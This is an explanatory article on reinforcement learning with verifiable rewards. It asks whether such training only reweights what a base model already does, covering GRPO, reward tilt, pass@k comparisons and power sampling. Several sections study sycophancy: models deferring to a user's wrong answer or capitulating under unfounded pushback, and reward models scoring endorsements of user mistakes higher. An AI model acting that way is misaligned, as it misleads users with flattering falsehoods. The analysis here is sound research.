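# Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards as reweighting of what the base model already does

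## What is reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, and what is the reweighting claim?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, trains large language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes those marked right more probable and the others less so. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name in *Tülu 3* for the last stage of an openly published training recipe. The method became popular in 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

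Researchers disagree about whether this training mostly makes some of a model's existing behaviours more frequent and others rarer, or teaches the model things it could not do before. Most of the argument concerns mathematics and programming, but a model also has conversational habits before this training starts, such as giving way to a user's opinion, and a program that checks sums does not score those.

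### From raw text to checked answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws a token, and repeats. Training adjusts the numerical parameters that determine those probabilities, and developers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, during training. The Allen Institute for AI has published checkpoints from each training stage for two model families, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, so outsiders can test the same model before and after each stage.

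In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The model that Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3* trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on another 100 billion chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, and then went through a short extension stage for long documents. The result is the base model, meaning the model before any instruction or preference training, although the Olmo 3 developers deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the 100 billion tokens to prepare the model for later stages.

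Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate good responses to example prompts, of which Lambert and colleagues used 939,344. Preference training comes next and uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Both open recipes use direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Verifiable-reward training comes last. In Tülu 3, it covered math problems and instructions that a program can check, such as a request for exactly three paragraphs.

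Some runs skip the middle of this sequence. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly on a base model, and the Olmo 3 release includes a similar variant, Olmo 3 RL-Zero. R1-Zero's text was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added more stages for DeepSeek-R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes SFT on a few thousand conversational examples, then reinforcement learning, another round of SFT, and a second round of reinforcement learning that also aimed at helpfulness and harmlessness. Work on code usually begins from an instruction-tuned model, because training on code straight from a base model tends to be unstable.

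The starting checkpoint of a verifiable-reward run may be a base model or one that has already gone through SFT and DPO. Papers often call both a "base model". This does little harm when the subject is algebra, but it matters a good deal for conversational habits, because a habit learned in SFT is already present when the run starts yet may be missing from the base model.

### One training step

The program that assigns the reward is called the checker. For mathematics, it usually extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference, returning 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, it runs the response against a set of tests. Checkers are sometimes wrong. For example, one that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the reference is "1/2" (Gupta and Joshi, 2026, *Checking the Checkers*).

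Suppose the current model writes eight complete responses, called rollouts, to the question of how many positive divisors 360 has. The correct answer is 24. *WildTrace* (2026) also used groups of eight when rerunning the Olmo 3 recipe from SFT through DPO to reinforcement learning. If two rollouts end in 24 and six end in something else, the checker returns two ones and six zeros, because it looks only at the final answers.

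The training now needs a standard by which to judge a reward of 1 or 0. Older algorithms trained a second model, a critic, to predict how well a response ought to do. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped the critic and took the standard from the group of rollouts itself. Their algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now underlies most open work of this kind. It gives each rollout an advantage:

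advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

In the example, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct rollout therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. The exact values depend on the software because, as *OR Else* (2026) notes, conventions for the standard deviation differ. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by seven instead of eight gives +1.62 and −0.54.

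The update then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of the two correct rollouts more probable where they occurred, each with a weight of 1.73, and the tokens of the six wrong rollouts less probable, each with a weight of 0.58. A cap on the objective keeps each update small. In the *WildTrace* run, the objective stopped improving once a token in a correct rollout was 1.272 times as probable as before, or a token in a wrong one had fallen to 0.8 of its earlier probability. Standard GRPO also subtracts a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy, but the Olmo 3 developers removed it. The model then writes new rollouts for other problems and the cycle repeats, 450 times in the *WildTrace* run.

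All tokens in a rollout share one advantage, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. If a correct rollout contains a false start and then recovers, the update raises the probability of the false start too, along with the rollout's tone and any stock phrases. Over many rollouts these effects should mostly cancel, except for features that tend to occur alongside correct answers.

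How much weight a rollout receives depends on how the rest of its group did.

| Correct out of 8 | Mean reward | Advantage, correct | Advantage, wrong | Without the division (correct / wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 | none / 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.875 / −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 / −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.5 / −0.5 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.125 / −0.875 |
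| 8 | 1 | 0 | none | 0 / none |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to lopsided groups. A single success among eight rollouts gets an advantage of +2.65, and a single failure gets −2.65. Ettinger and colleagues regard this as a bias and leave the division out, so in their version the worked example gives +0.75 and −0.25. With either formula, every advantage is zero when all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, as in the top and bottom rows of the table. A problem that the model fails every time therefore has no effect on it, even if the model had much to learn from that problem. The Olmo 3 developers discard such groups. Before training their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, they also removed every problem that the starting checkpoint solved in more than five of eight attempts.

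### Two accounts of what the training does

The reweighting claim is that training on verifiable rewards changes how often a model gives responses that its starting checkpoint could already give, and seldom adds new ones. On this account, the model could already produce both correct solutions in the divisor example, and the update only made them more frequent; over thousands of problems, a method that the model used one time in four becomes the one it nearly always uses. Because a language model gives every string of tokens some tiny probability, "could" here means that the response turns up in a feasible number of samples, roughly a hundred to a thousand. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the reasoning abilities of trained models "originate from and are bounded by the base model". Taken literally, the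 claim is that training multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that depends on its reward.

The rival claim is that the training teaches new abilities. It draws on reinforcement learning in games, where programs playing Go or Atari titles found strategies that nobody had shown them. For language models, the usual example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had no SFT to supply examples of careful reasoning. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) holds that reflection and the exploration of alternative approaches "naturally arise during the training" of that model. DeepSeek's researchers described an "aha moment" at which the model began to reconsider what it had just written, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) associates this behaviour with phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively". Deciding between the two claims requires counting how often the base model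 already wrote such things. If it did so in one response out of fifty, reweighting would be enough to explain the change.

GRPO trains only on text that the model has just produced, whereas SFT trains on text that someone else wrote. A method that never appears in any GRPO rollout therefore never receives a positive advantage, which seems to favour reweighting. But the model changes between steps. Rollouts at step 400 come from a model that 399 updates have already altered, and many small shifts could lead to responses that the starting checkpoint would not have produced in any feasible number of samples. The parameters are also shared across problems, so what training reinforces on one problem can combine with what it reinforces on another. Whether this happens to any important extent is an empirical question.

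### Deference, capitulation and the question about them

Sycophancy means favouring a user's view or feelings over accuracy or sound judgment. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate two behaviours that the term covers.

Deference is moving an answer toward a view the user has stated. Suppose a user asks which planet in the solar system has the shortest day, and the model correctly answers Jupiter. Another user writes, "I think it's Saturn. Which planet has the shortest day?", and the same model answers Saturn.

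Capitulation is giving up an answer because the user objects. Here the user asks the plain question and the model answers Jupiter. The user replies, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The model apologises and says the answer is Saturn, although the user offered no fact or argument. In the deference example, the user gave their view before the model had answered.

Studies use these words differently, and many use neither. Yao and colleagues use a wider definition of deference than the one above, counting cases where a model follows a claim that the prompt attributes to a professor, a stranger or a note on a desk. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) uses the term "yielding". Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, apply the word "sycophancy" to three separate tests. One measures how often a model drops a correct answer after a rebuttal,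 which is capitulation. Another measures how often it sides with the user's stated opinion on politics, philosophy or language research, which is deference on questions without an agreed answer. The third measures how far a model protects the user's self-image when giving advice, for instance by validating feelings or avoiding direct guidance, which is neither capitulation nor deference. Two papers can therefore correctly report opposite trends in "sycophancy" if they measure different things.

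In verifiable-reward training, the checker scores only the answer, and the usual problem is an exercise that includes no user's opinion. None of the eight rollouts on the divisor problem can defer, because the prompt contains no opinion to defer to, so the advantages carry no information about deference. The update still changes parameters that the model uses in conversation, so deference could increase, decrease or stay the same as a side effect. If the model defers to users both before and after training, does the reweighting claim explain why?

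If deference persists after training, that alone is weak evidence for the reweighting claim. A method that only rearranges existing behaviour might be expected to leave an unscored habit in place, but a method that taught entirely new mathematics could also leave deference untouched, because no training problem called for it. The assumption that the reward ignores manners also needs checking for each recipe. It fits the last stage of Tülu 3 well. But for the Olmo 3 models built for ordinary chat, about 29 percent of the prompts in the reinforcement-learning stage were general conversation, where another language model graded the quality of each response, and its grades may well depend on how agreeable an answer sounds.

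## What does reweighting predict, if the claim is taken literally?

Taken literally, the reweighting claim covers every response, including responses that differ in ways the reward does not measure, so it makes a prediction about deference as well as mathematics. The formula behind it comes from a simplified problem in which the trainer can set the probability of each possible response directly, separately for each prompt, rather than through a neural network.

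### The formula

Write p(y) for the probability that the starting checkpoint gives response y, q(y) for its probability after training, and r(y) for its reward. The trainer wants a high average reward but also wants to stay near the starting checkpoint. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q‖p) = sum over all responses y of q(y) × log( q(y) / p(y) )

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they separate. The drift penalty in standard GRPO is of this type. The trainer therefore maximises

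average reward under q − β × KL(q‖p)

where β sets the price of moving away. Adding a little probability to response y changes this objective at the rate r(y) − β × (log(q(y)/p(y)) + 1). At the best q, the rate must be the same for every response, since otherwise the trainer could gain by moving probability from a response with a low rate to one with a high rate. So log(q(y)/p(y)) equals r(y)/β plus a constant, and

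q(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ÷ Z

Z is the sum of p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the new probabilities add up to one. This is an exponential tilt of the old probabilities, or reward tilt for short. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, prove that no other q does as well. (They use β for what is 1/β here, as do several other papers.)

Because a checker returns only 0 or 1, the tilt multiplies the probability of every correct response by E/Z and of every wrong one by 1/Z. Here E = exp(1/β), Z = 1 − c + cE, and c is the probability that the starting checkpoint answers correctly. Suppose the checkpoint gets the divisor problem right 25 percent of the time, and take E = e² ≈ 7.39, a value chosen for convenience. Then Z is about 2.60 and the success rate rises to 71 percent. If half of the correct responses listed the divisors one by one and the other half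 used the prime factorisation, the split stays half and half. The wrong answers also keep their relative proportions.

Wu and colleagues also derive the formula another way. Among all sets of probabilities that reach a given success rate, the tilt has the smallest KL divergence from the starting checkpoint, which makes it a KL projection. The conference paper *On the Limits of RLVR* relies on the same idea when it describes verifiable-reward training as a "conservative reweighting mechanism". Its abstract also reports that training lowers entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, and narrows the set of correct solutions. Neither effect follows from the projection. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a tilt of strength 9 raises a model's success rate from 10 percent to 50 percent. With one right and one wrong response, entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.693. The same tilt takes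 a model that starts at 50 percent to 90 percent, and entropy falls by the same amount.

The tilt also cannot lower pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, because it never lowers the chance that a single attempt succeeds. A trained model with a lower pass@k than its starting checkpoint at large k therefore contradicts the literal formula, even though researchers often cite such drops as evidence for reweighting in the looser sense.

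### Training without a penalty

Without the KL penalty, which the Olmo 3 recipe omits, the objective has no single optimum, because any distribution that puts all its probability on correct responses is optimal. Which optimum training reaches depends on the path it takes.

One well-studied route is the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of each update by how much the probabilities change rather than how much the parameters do. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) explains that each update solves a small version of the problem above, with the current model in place of the starting checkpoint. An update with step size η multiplies each response's probability by exp(η × reward) and renormalises. These multipliers compound over training, so the final probability is the original one times exp(total step size × reward), again renormalised. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms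 Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the general form of this result. The total step size plays the role of 1/β, so 400 updates with a step size of 0.005 produce the same tilt as β = 0.5, or E = e².

GRPO departs from this in two ways. First, it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantages of correct and wrong rollouts then differ by 2.00 when four of eight rollouts are correct, and by 3.02 when one of eight is correct. In the Olmo 3 version, which omits the division, the gap is always 1. Correct rollouts for the same problem still all get the same advantage, so the division makes the tilt faster on some problems than on others. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) treats the division this way and shows that the remaining error is small when the standard deviation changes slowly.

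The second departure from the formula is more serious. GRPO follows the ordinary gradient. In a toy model with one adjustable score per response, this gradient moves each score in proportion to the response's advantage and its current probability, because a common response turns up in more rollouts. If one correct response has a probability of 20 percent and another has 5 percent, the first response's score rises four times as much. The tilt would keep the ratio of their probabilities at four to one, but the ordinary gradient increases it.

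Several theoretical papers make this point. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that the natural gradient preserves the ratios among the best options but the ordinary gradient does not. In the model of *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training without a KL penalty collapses onto whichever valid strategies had the largest initial probability. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) uses the tilt in its analysis but calls it an idealised simplification, chosen because it is easy to solve. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes GRPO with an error-free checker as "pure selection", though in its equation the strength of selection depends on a response's current probability as well as its reward.

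The literal formula describes an idealised algorithm, and the algorithm used in practice probably favours correct responses that were already common. The formula is still a useful reference point because we can measure departures from it.

### What happens to a trait that the checker does not score

Take any trait that a response either has or lacks, such as deferring to the user, apologising, or using a table. Let t be the share of the starting checkpoint's responses that have the trait, a the success rate of those responses, and b the success rate of the rest. The tilt multiplies a correct response by E and a wrong one by 1 before renormalising, so responses with the trait grow on average by the factor 1 + a(E − 1), and the others by 1 + b(E − 1). Dividing by Z and subtracting the old share gives

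change in the trait's share = t × (1 − t) × (a − b) × (E − 1) ÷ Z

Everything on the right except (a − b) is positive, or zero if the trait is always or never present. The trait therefore becomes more common if responses with it are correct more often than the others, and rarer if they are correct less often. If the two success rates are equal, its share does not change, however long training lasts. The share can change even if the checker does not detect the trait, as long as the trait is correlated with correctness.

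*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves the more general result from which this one follows. The paper examines when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which scores responses with a reward model trained on human comparisons, increases agreement with a user's false belief. Its first theorem shows that the change in any behaviour equals that behaviour's covariance with exp(r/β) across the starting model's responses, divided by Z. Agreement therefore grows if agreeing responses are overrepresented among those the reward model scores highly.

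A second theorem covers weak optimisation, where the tilt is small. In this case, agreement grows if agreeing responses get a higher mean reward than corrections do. Under strong optimisation, comparing means can give the wrong prediction because the exponential gives great weight to extreme scores. A few agreeing responses with very high rewards can then increase agreement even when corrections score better on average.

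That complication disappears with a checker. Rewards of 0 and 1 have no extreme tail, and the growth factor 1 + a(E − 1) rises linearly with the success rate, so comparing the two success rates gives the right direction at every strength of training. On prompts where the user holds a false belief, a response that adopts the belief as its final answer scores 0, so a is zero and, under the formula, deference can only fall or stay the same. Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would keep training from increasing it. With a correct checker, that penalty is zero. They remark that a verifiable reward that favoured agreement would be misspecified, whereas a preference reward can favour it simply because the people who compared the responses did.

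Their experiments concern reward models but test the same logic. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first one, the researchers generated 128 responses, 64 under an instruction to endorse the user's mistake and 64 under an instruction to correct it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. The researchers then drew N responses from an instruction-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward. As N grew, agreement rose on the questions where the reward model had favoured it and fell on the others. The measured gap in reward only approximates the quantity in the theorem, because the instructed responses stand in for what the model would say unprompted, but it correctly predicted the direction of change for both groups of questions.

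#### A worked example

Suppose the user suggests a wrong answer in the prompt. The starting checkpoint defers to it 40 percent of the time, gives some other wrong answer 30 percent of the time, and gives the right answer 30 percent of the time. Again let E = e². The right answers have weight 0.3 × 7.39 = 2.22 and the two kinds of wrong answer keep weights of 0.4 and 0.3, so Z is 2.92. Deference falls to 0.4 / 2.92, or about 14 percent, the other wrong answers fall to 10 percent, and the right answer rises to 76 percent. Deference is still four-thirds as common as the other wrong answers, because the checker gives both the same reward.

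In another prompt, the user asks for the number of divisors of 360 and adds that number theory is the most beautiful part of mathematics, a view that has no bearing on the answer. The model endorses the remark in 40 percent of its responses, and it gets the number right 30 percent of the time whether or not it endorses the remark. After the same tilt, it gets the number right 76 percent of the time and still endorses the remark 40 percent of the time.

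The factor t(1 − t) is small when t is near 1, so a very strong habit is hard to reweight away even when the reward counts against it. If the checkpoint had deferred 99 percent of the time, with half of the remaining responses correct, the same tilt would have reduced deference only to 96 percent. Reweighting can also increase deference. If the user's suggestion is correct, deferring earns the reward, and with the other 60 percent of responses split evenly between right and wrong, deference rises from 40 to 54 percent.

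### Reward tilt and power sharpening

Researchers often use "reweighting" and "sharpening" as if they were the same thing. Sharpening concentrates probability on responses that were already likely, whether or not they are correct. The standard formal version is the power distribution, which raises every response's old probability to an exponent α greater than 1 and renormalises:

q(y) = p(y)^α ÷ (sum over all responses of p(y)^α)

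No reward appears in this formula. If a model has only two possible responses, with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, an exponent of 3 gives weights of 0.216 and 0.064, which normalize to 77 and 23 percent. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) points out that raising probabilities to a power is itself a reward tilt, with the logarithm of the model's own probability as the reward, so responses that were already more probable get a higher reward.

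The two operations give different predictions for the example prompts. In the power column, each kind of response counts as a single response.

| Kind of response | Before | Reward tilt, E = e² | Power sharpening, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests a wrong answer: model defers | 40% | 14% | 54% |
| Same prompt: another wrong answer | 30% | 10% | 23% |
| Same prompt: the right answer | 30% | 76% | 23% |
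| Irrelevant remark: model endorses it | 40% | 40% | 23% |

The two formulas predict opposite changes in deference on the first prompt. The last row suggests a possible test using a trait unrelated to correctness. The tilt leaves the trait's share unchanged, while sharpening makes it more common if most responses already have it and rarer if most don't.

In practice the test is harder than the table suggests, because the power distribution acts on complete responses and a habit covers many of them. Suppose a habit accounts for 60 percent of responses, spread evenly over 100 wordings, while the alternative accounts for 40 percent, spread evenly over 10. Each wording of the habit then has a probability of 0.6 percent, and each wording of the alternative 4 percent. An exponent of 3 cuts the habit from 60 percent to about 3 percent. Predicting how sharpening affects deference therefore requires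 knowing how varied the deferential responses are, as well as how common.

#### What sharpening achieves without training

If verifiable-reward training were mostly sharpening, we should be able to get much of its benefit by changing how we sample from the starting checkpoint. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this on three models of modest size, without training data, a checker or any changes to the parameters.

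Sampling exactly from the power distribution is infeasible because the sum in the formula runs over every possible response. Lowering the temperature, which makes each next token more predictable, does not produce the same distribution, because it sharpens the choice of each token without regard to how probability is spread over the continuations. Suppose one opening word leads to a single response with probability 0.4, and another leads to three responses with probability 0.2 each. With an exponent of 2, low temperature gives the words weights of 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.6² = 0.36, making the second more likely. The power distribution gives them weights of 0.4² = 0.16 and 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, making the first more likely.

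Karan and Du therefore used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution whose normalizing constant is unknown, with an exponent of 4. The sampler generates a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far, and regenerates everything after it. It then accepts the new version with a probability that depends on the likelihood of each version under the model. After ten attempts, it moves to the next block. The table compares the sampler's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, with the results of GRPO training on similar problems.

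| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling came within four points of GRPO. On the Phi model it did better than GRPO, but GRPO had barely improved that model, so the comparison is weak. Power sampling also beat GRPO on a programming test for all three models, although the GRPO runs had trained only on mathematics. Power sampling generated about nine times as many tokens per answer. Low temperature, which needs no extra tokens, accounts for 19 of the 25 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained.

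Meng, Xie and Chen (2026), in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*, repeated the comparison with GRPO models they trained themselves. Their sampler adds to the power distribution a second factor that favours responses for which the model's inner layers settle late on each next token. It did slightly worse than GRPO on mathematics and better on graduate-level science questions for all three of their models.

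Karan and Du's results show that the starting models already gave a higher probability to correct reasoning than ordinary sampling would suggest. The results are weaker evidence that GRPO works by sharpening, since two procedures can reach similar accuracy in different ways. Talwar and colleagues also doubt that power sampling owes its gains to the power distribution. They found that, as the exponent grows, the Metropolis–Hastings sampler behaves like a simple search that keeps whichever version is more probable. They make a similar criticism of *Power-SMC* (2026), a faster method that had matched or beaten the original sampler in 13 of 16 comparisons. Power-SMC develops many drafts in parallel, and in a test with 64 drafts, all the surviving drafts came from only six different beginnings.

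A simple rule that repeatedly kept the most probable partial drafts reproduced most of the gains. Talwar and colleagues then fine-tuned models to match the power distribution directly, which brought them much closer to it. The improvement over low-temperature sampling was noisy and appeared only when the starting model already suited the task. These results support a more modest claim, that selecting responses to which the model assigns high probability often improves accuracy.

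### What the formula leaves out

The tilt assumes that the trainer knows the reward of every possible response, but GRPO samples only a handful. If the starting checkpoint solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a tilt with 1/β = 10 would raise its success rate to about 96 percent. But only 0.8 percent of groups of eight rollouts would contain a correct one, and the rest would produce advantages of zero. The number of rollouts therefore limits in practice which correct responses reweighting can make common.

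Sampling also adds noise. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) analyses simple choice problems with random rewards and finds that the probabilities follow the idealised path plus random drift. A trait unrelated to correctness might therefore become more or less common in a particular run, even though reweighting predicts no change on average.

The formula also treats each prompt separately, while a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) models each update as an attempt to fit the network to a tilted target, which it may match only approximately. Sharing parameters can also reverse the effect on individual prompts. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* considers a model that draws on one common set of strategies for every prompt. Training then multiplies each strategy's weight by an exponential of its average success over all prompts.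 If one strategy succeeds 60 percent of the time on average and another 40 percent, training favours the first even on problems where only the second works. A separate tilt for each prompt would favour the second on those problems.

For prompts that never appear in training, such as ordinary conversations, the formula has no reward to apply, so taken literally it predicts that the model's response probabilities stay the same. This assumes that training on one prompt doesn't affect the others, which is false for a neural network. If training on mathematics favours a strategy such as working out the answer before responding to the user's suggestion, the model may do the same in conversation and defer less. Training could equally well favour accepting whatever the prompt states, because the statements in most exercises are true. Which of these happens, if either does, depends on how the network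 generalises, which the tilt formula doesn't describe.

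## Can a trained model solve problems that its starting model cannot?

Training on verifiable rewards raises a model's success rate on a single attempt, but this would happen whether training adds new abilities or only reweights existing ones. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers give the starting checkpoint and the trained model many attempts at the same problems and count how many problems each solves at least once. If training only makes rare successes common, the starting checkpoint should catch up once it has enough attempts.

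### Counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds

The measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If a model solves problem i with probability p_i on each attempt, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p_i)^k, so

pass@k = average over all problems of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k

Nobody knows p_i exactly. Researchers draw n responses per problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. Putting c/n in place of p_i gives a biased estimate, so Yue and colleagues use the standard unbiased one:

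1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k responses, out of the n sampled, that contain no correct response. With one correct response out of 128, the estimate of pass@64 is 0.5, while the earlier formula with 1/128 gives 0.39. When k equals n, the estimate for a problem is 1 if any response was correct and 0 otherwise. The right-hand end of a pass@k curve therefore depends on whether a few rare successes happened to be sampled.

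Suppose a test has two problems. The starting checkpoint solves the easy one in 30 percent of attempts and the hard one in 2 percent. After training, the success rates are 95 percent on the easy problem and 0.1 percent on the hard one.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Starting checkpoint, pass@k | Trained model, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 64 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
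| 256 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The trained model does three times as well as the starting checkpoint when each gets one attempt, but the starting checkpoint does better once each gets seven. Even with 256 attempts, the trained model has only a 23 percent chance of solving the hard problem.

The reward tilt could not have lowered the success rate on the hard problem, but sharing parameters across problems can. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* proves that once the shared strategies specialise in different problems, every update that raises pass@1 lowers the success rate on some prompt. If the success rate falls on the hardest prompts, the pass@k curves of the starting and trained models must cross.

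### The comparison by Yue and colleagues

Yue and colleagues ran this comparison on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. Most of their mathematics models came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a public collection, and had been trained with GRPO from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters). Training started from true base models, used school-level word problems and the MATH training set, and rewarded only correctness. Yue and colleagues added Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two models with strong results on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for school students.

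They tested the mathematics models on six benchmarks, from the school-level GSM8K to AIME 2024. They drew 128 responses per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on the two smallest contest sets. Both models in each pair used a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and a limit of 16,384 tokens per response. The prompts contained no worked examples.

The code experiments started from models that had already gone through post-training. One was an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, which was then trained on 12,000 programming problems. Another, the starting model for DeepCoder-14B, had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses. For visual reasoning, the researchers themselves trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry problems with diagrams, and they removed multiple-choice questions from the tests.

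The pattern was similar in all three domains. The trained model led at k = 1, but its lead shrank as k grew, and the starting checkpoint passed it within tens or hundreds of attempts. The largest gap the paper quantifies is for the 32-billion-parameter model on Minerva, a benchmark with many physics questions, where the starting checkpoint led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, Oat-Zero and DAPO began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but still fell behind. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rates on Minerva help explain this pattern. After training, more problems had success rates near 100 percent, but more also had no successes at all.

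#### The solved problems and the text of the solutions

Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a block of 51 LiveCodeBench programming problems, the instruction-tuned starting checkpoint solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting checkpoint missed. The paper reasonably calls this an approximate subset relationship. The exception could support the rival account, that training adds new abilities, but lists like these can't show whether a model gained an ability or solved a problem by chance.

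The researchers also tested whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. For two AIME problems, they sampled 16 responses from each model and measured their perplexity under the base model. Perplexity is low when a model assigns high probability to each successive token of a text. The trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own, so they were the kind of text the base model tends to write.

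This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because it covers only two problems and because perplexity averages over tokens. If a 1,000-token solution depended on one step that the base model gave a one-in-a-million probability, that step would raise the solution's perplexity by only about 1.4 percent.

#### Six algorithms

To check whether the result depended on the algorithm, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH. Each run sampled eight rollouts per problem and had no KL penalty. They tested the models on 821 held-out Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500. The table also includes a GRPO run at a later step.

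| Model | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 97.2 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 | 73.5 | 96.6 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 75.0 | 97.4 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 96.4 |
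| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The algorithms perform similarly, and all of them leave most of the untrained model's potential unused. The best single-attempt score on the Omni-MATH test is 28.1 percent, 41 points below what the untrained model reaches with 256 attempts. But the table does not support the paper's statement that base models "consistently surpass" trained ones as the number of attempts, k, increases. At 256 attempts, all six trained models are slightly ahead on MATH500, and three are ahead on Omni-MATH by less than a point, though these are close to ties. The trained model falls clearly behind only with longer training. Between steps 150 and 450, GRPO gains 3 points on a single attempt but drops to 5 points below the untrained model at 256 attempts.

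Sampling 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly. Adding a KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, which is surprising because the penalty is meant to keep the model close to its starting model.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model can get a mathematics answer right by chance. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64 percent of the time. Allowing many attempts per problem (a large k) therefore inflates the score of whichever model gives more varied answers, usually the starting checkpoint.

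Yue and colleagues point out that guessing can hardly produce code that passes a full set of tests, and their curves for code look like those for mathematics. For mathematics, they read the responses by hand, focusing on problems that a model solved at least once but in fewer than 5 percent of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid derivation for 24 of its 25 such problems, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model occasionally got right without writing out any reasoning, which left 18 of 30. The base model had valid derivations for five of the six hard problems that the readers could judge, and the trained model for four of six.

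One valid derivation is enough to show that the base model can use a method, so the checks address the objection directly. But they cover few problems, and on AIME they cover only a 7-billion-parameter model.

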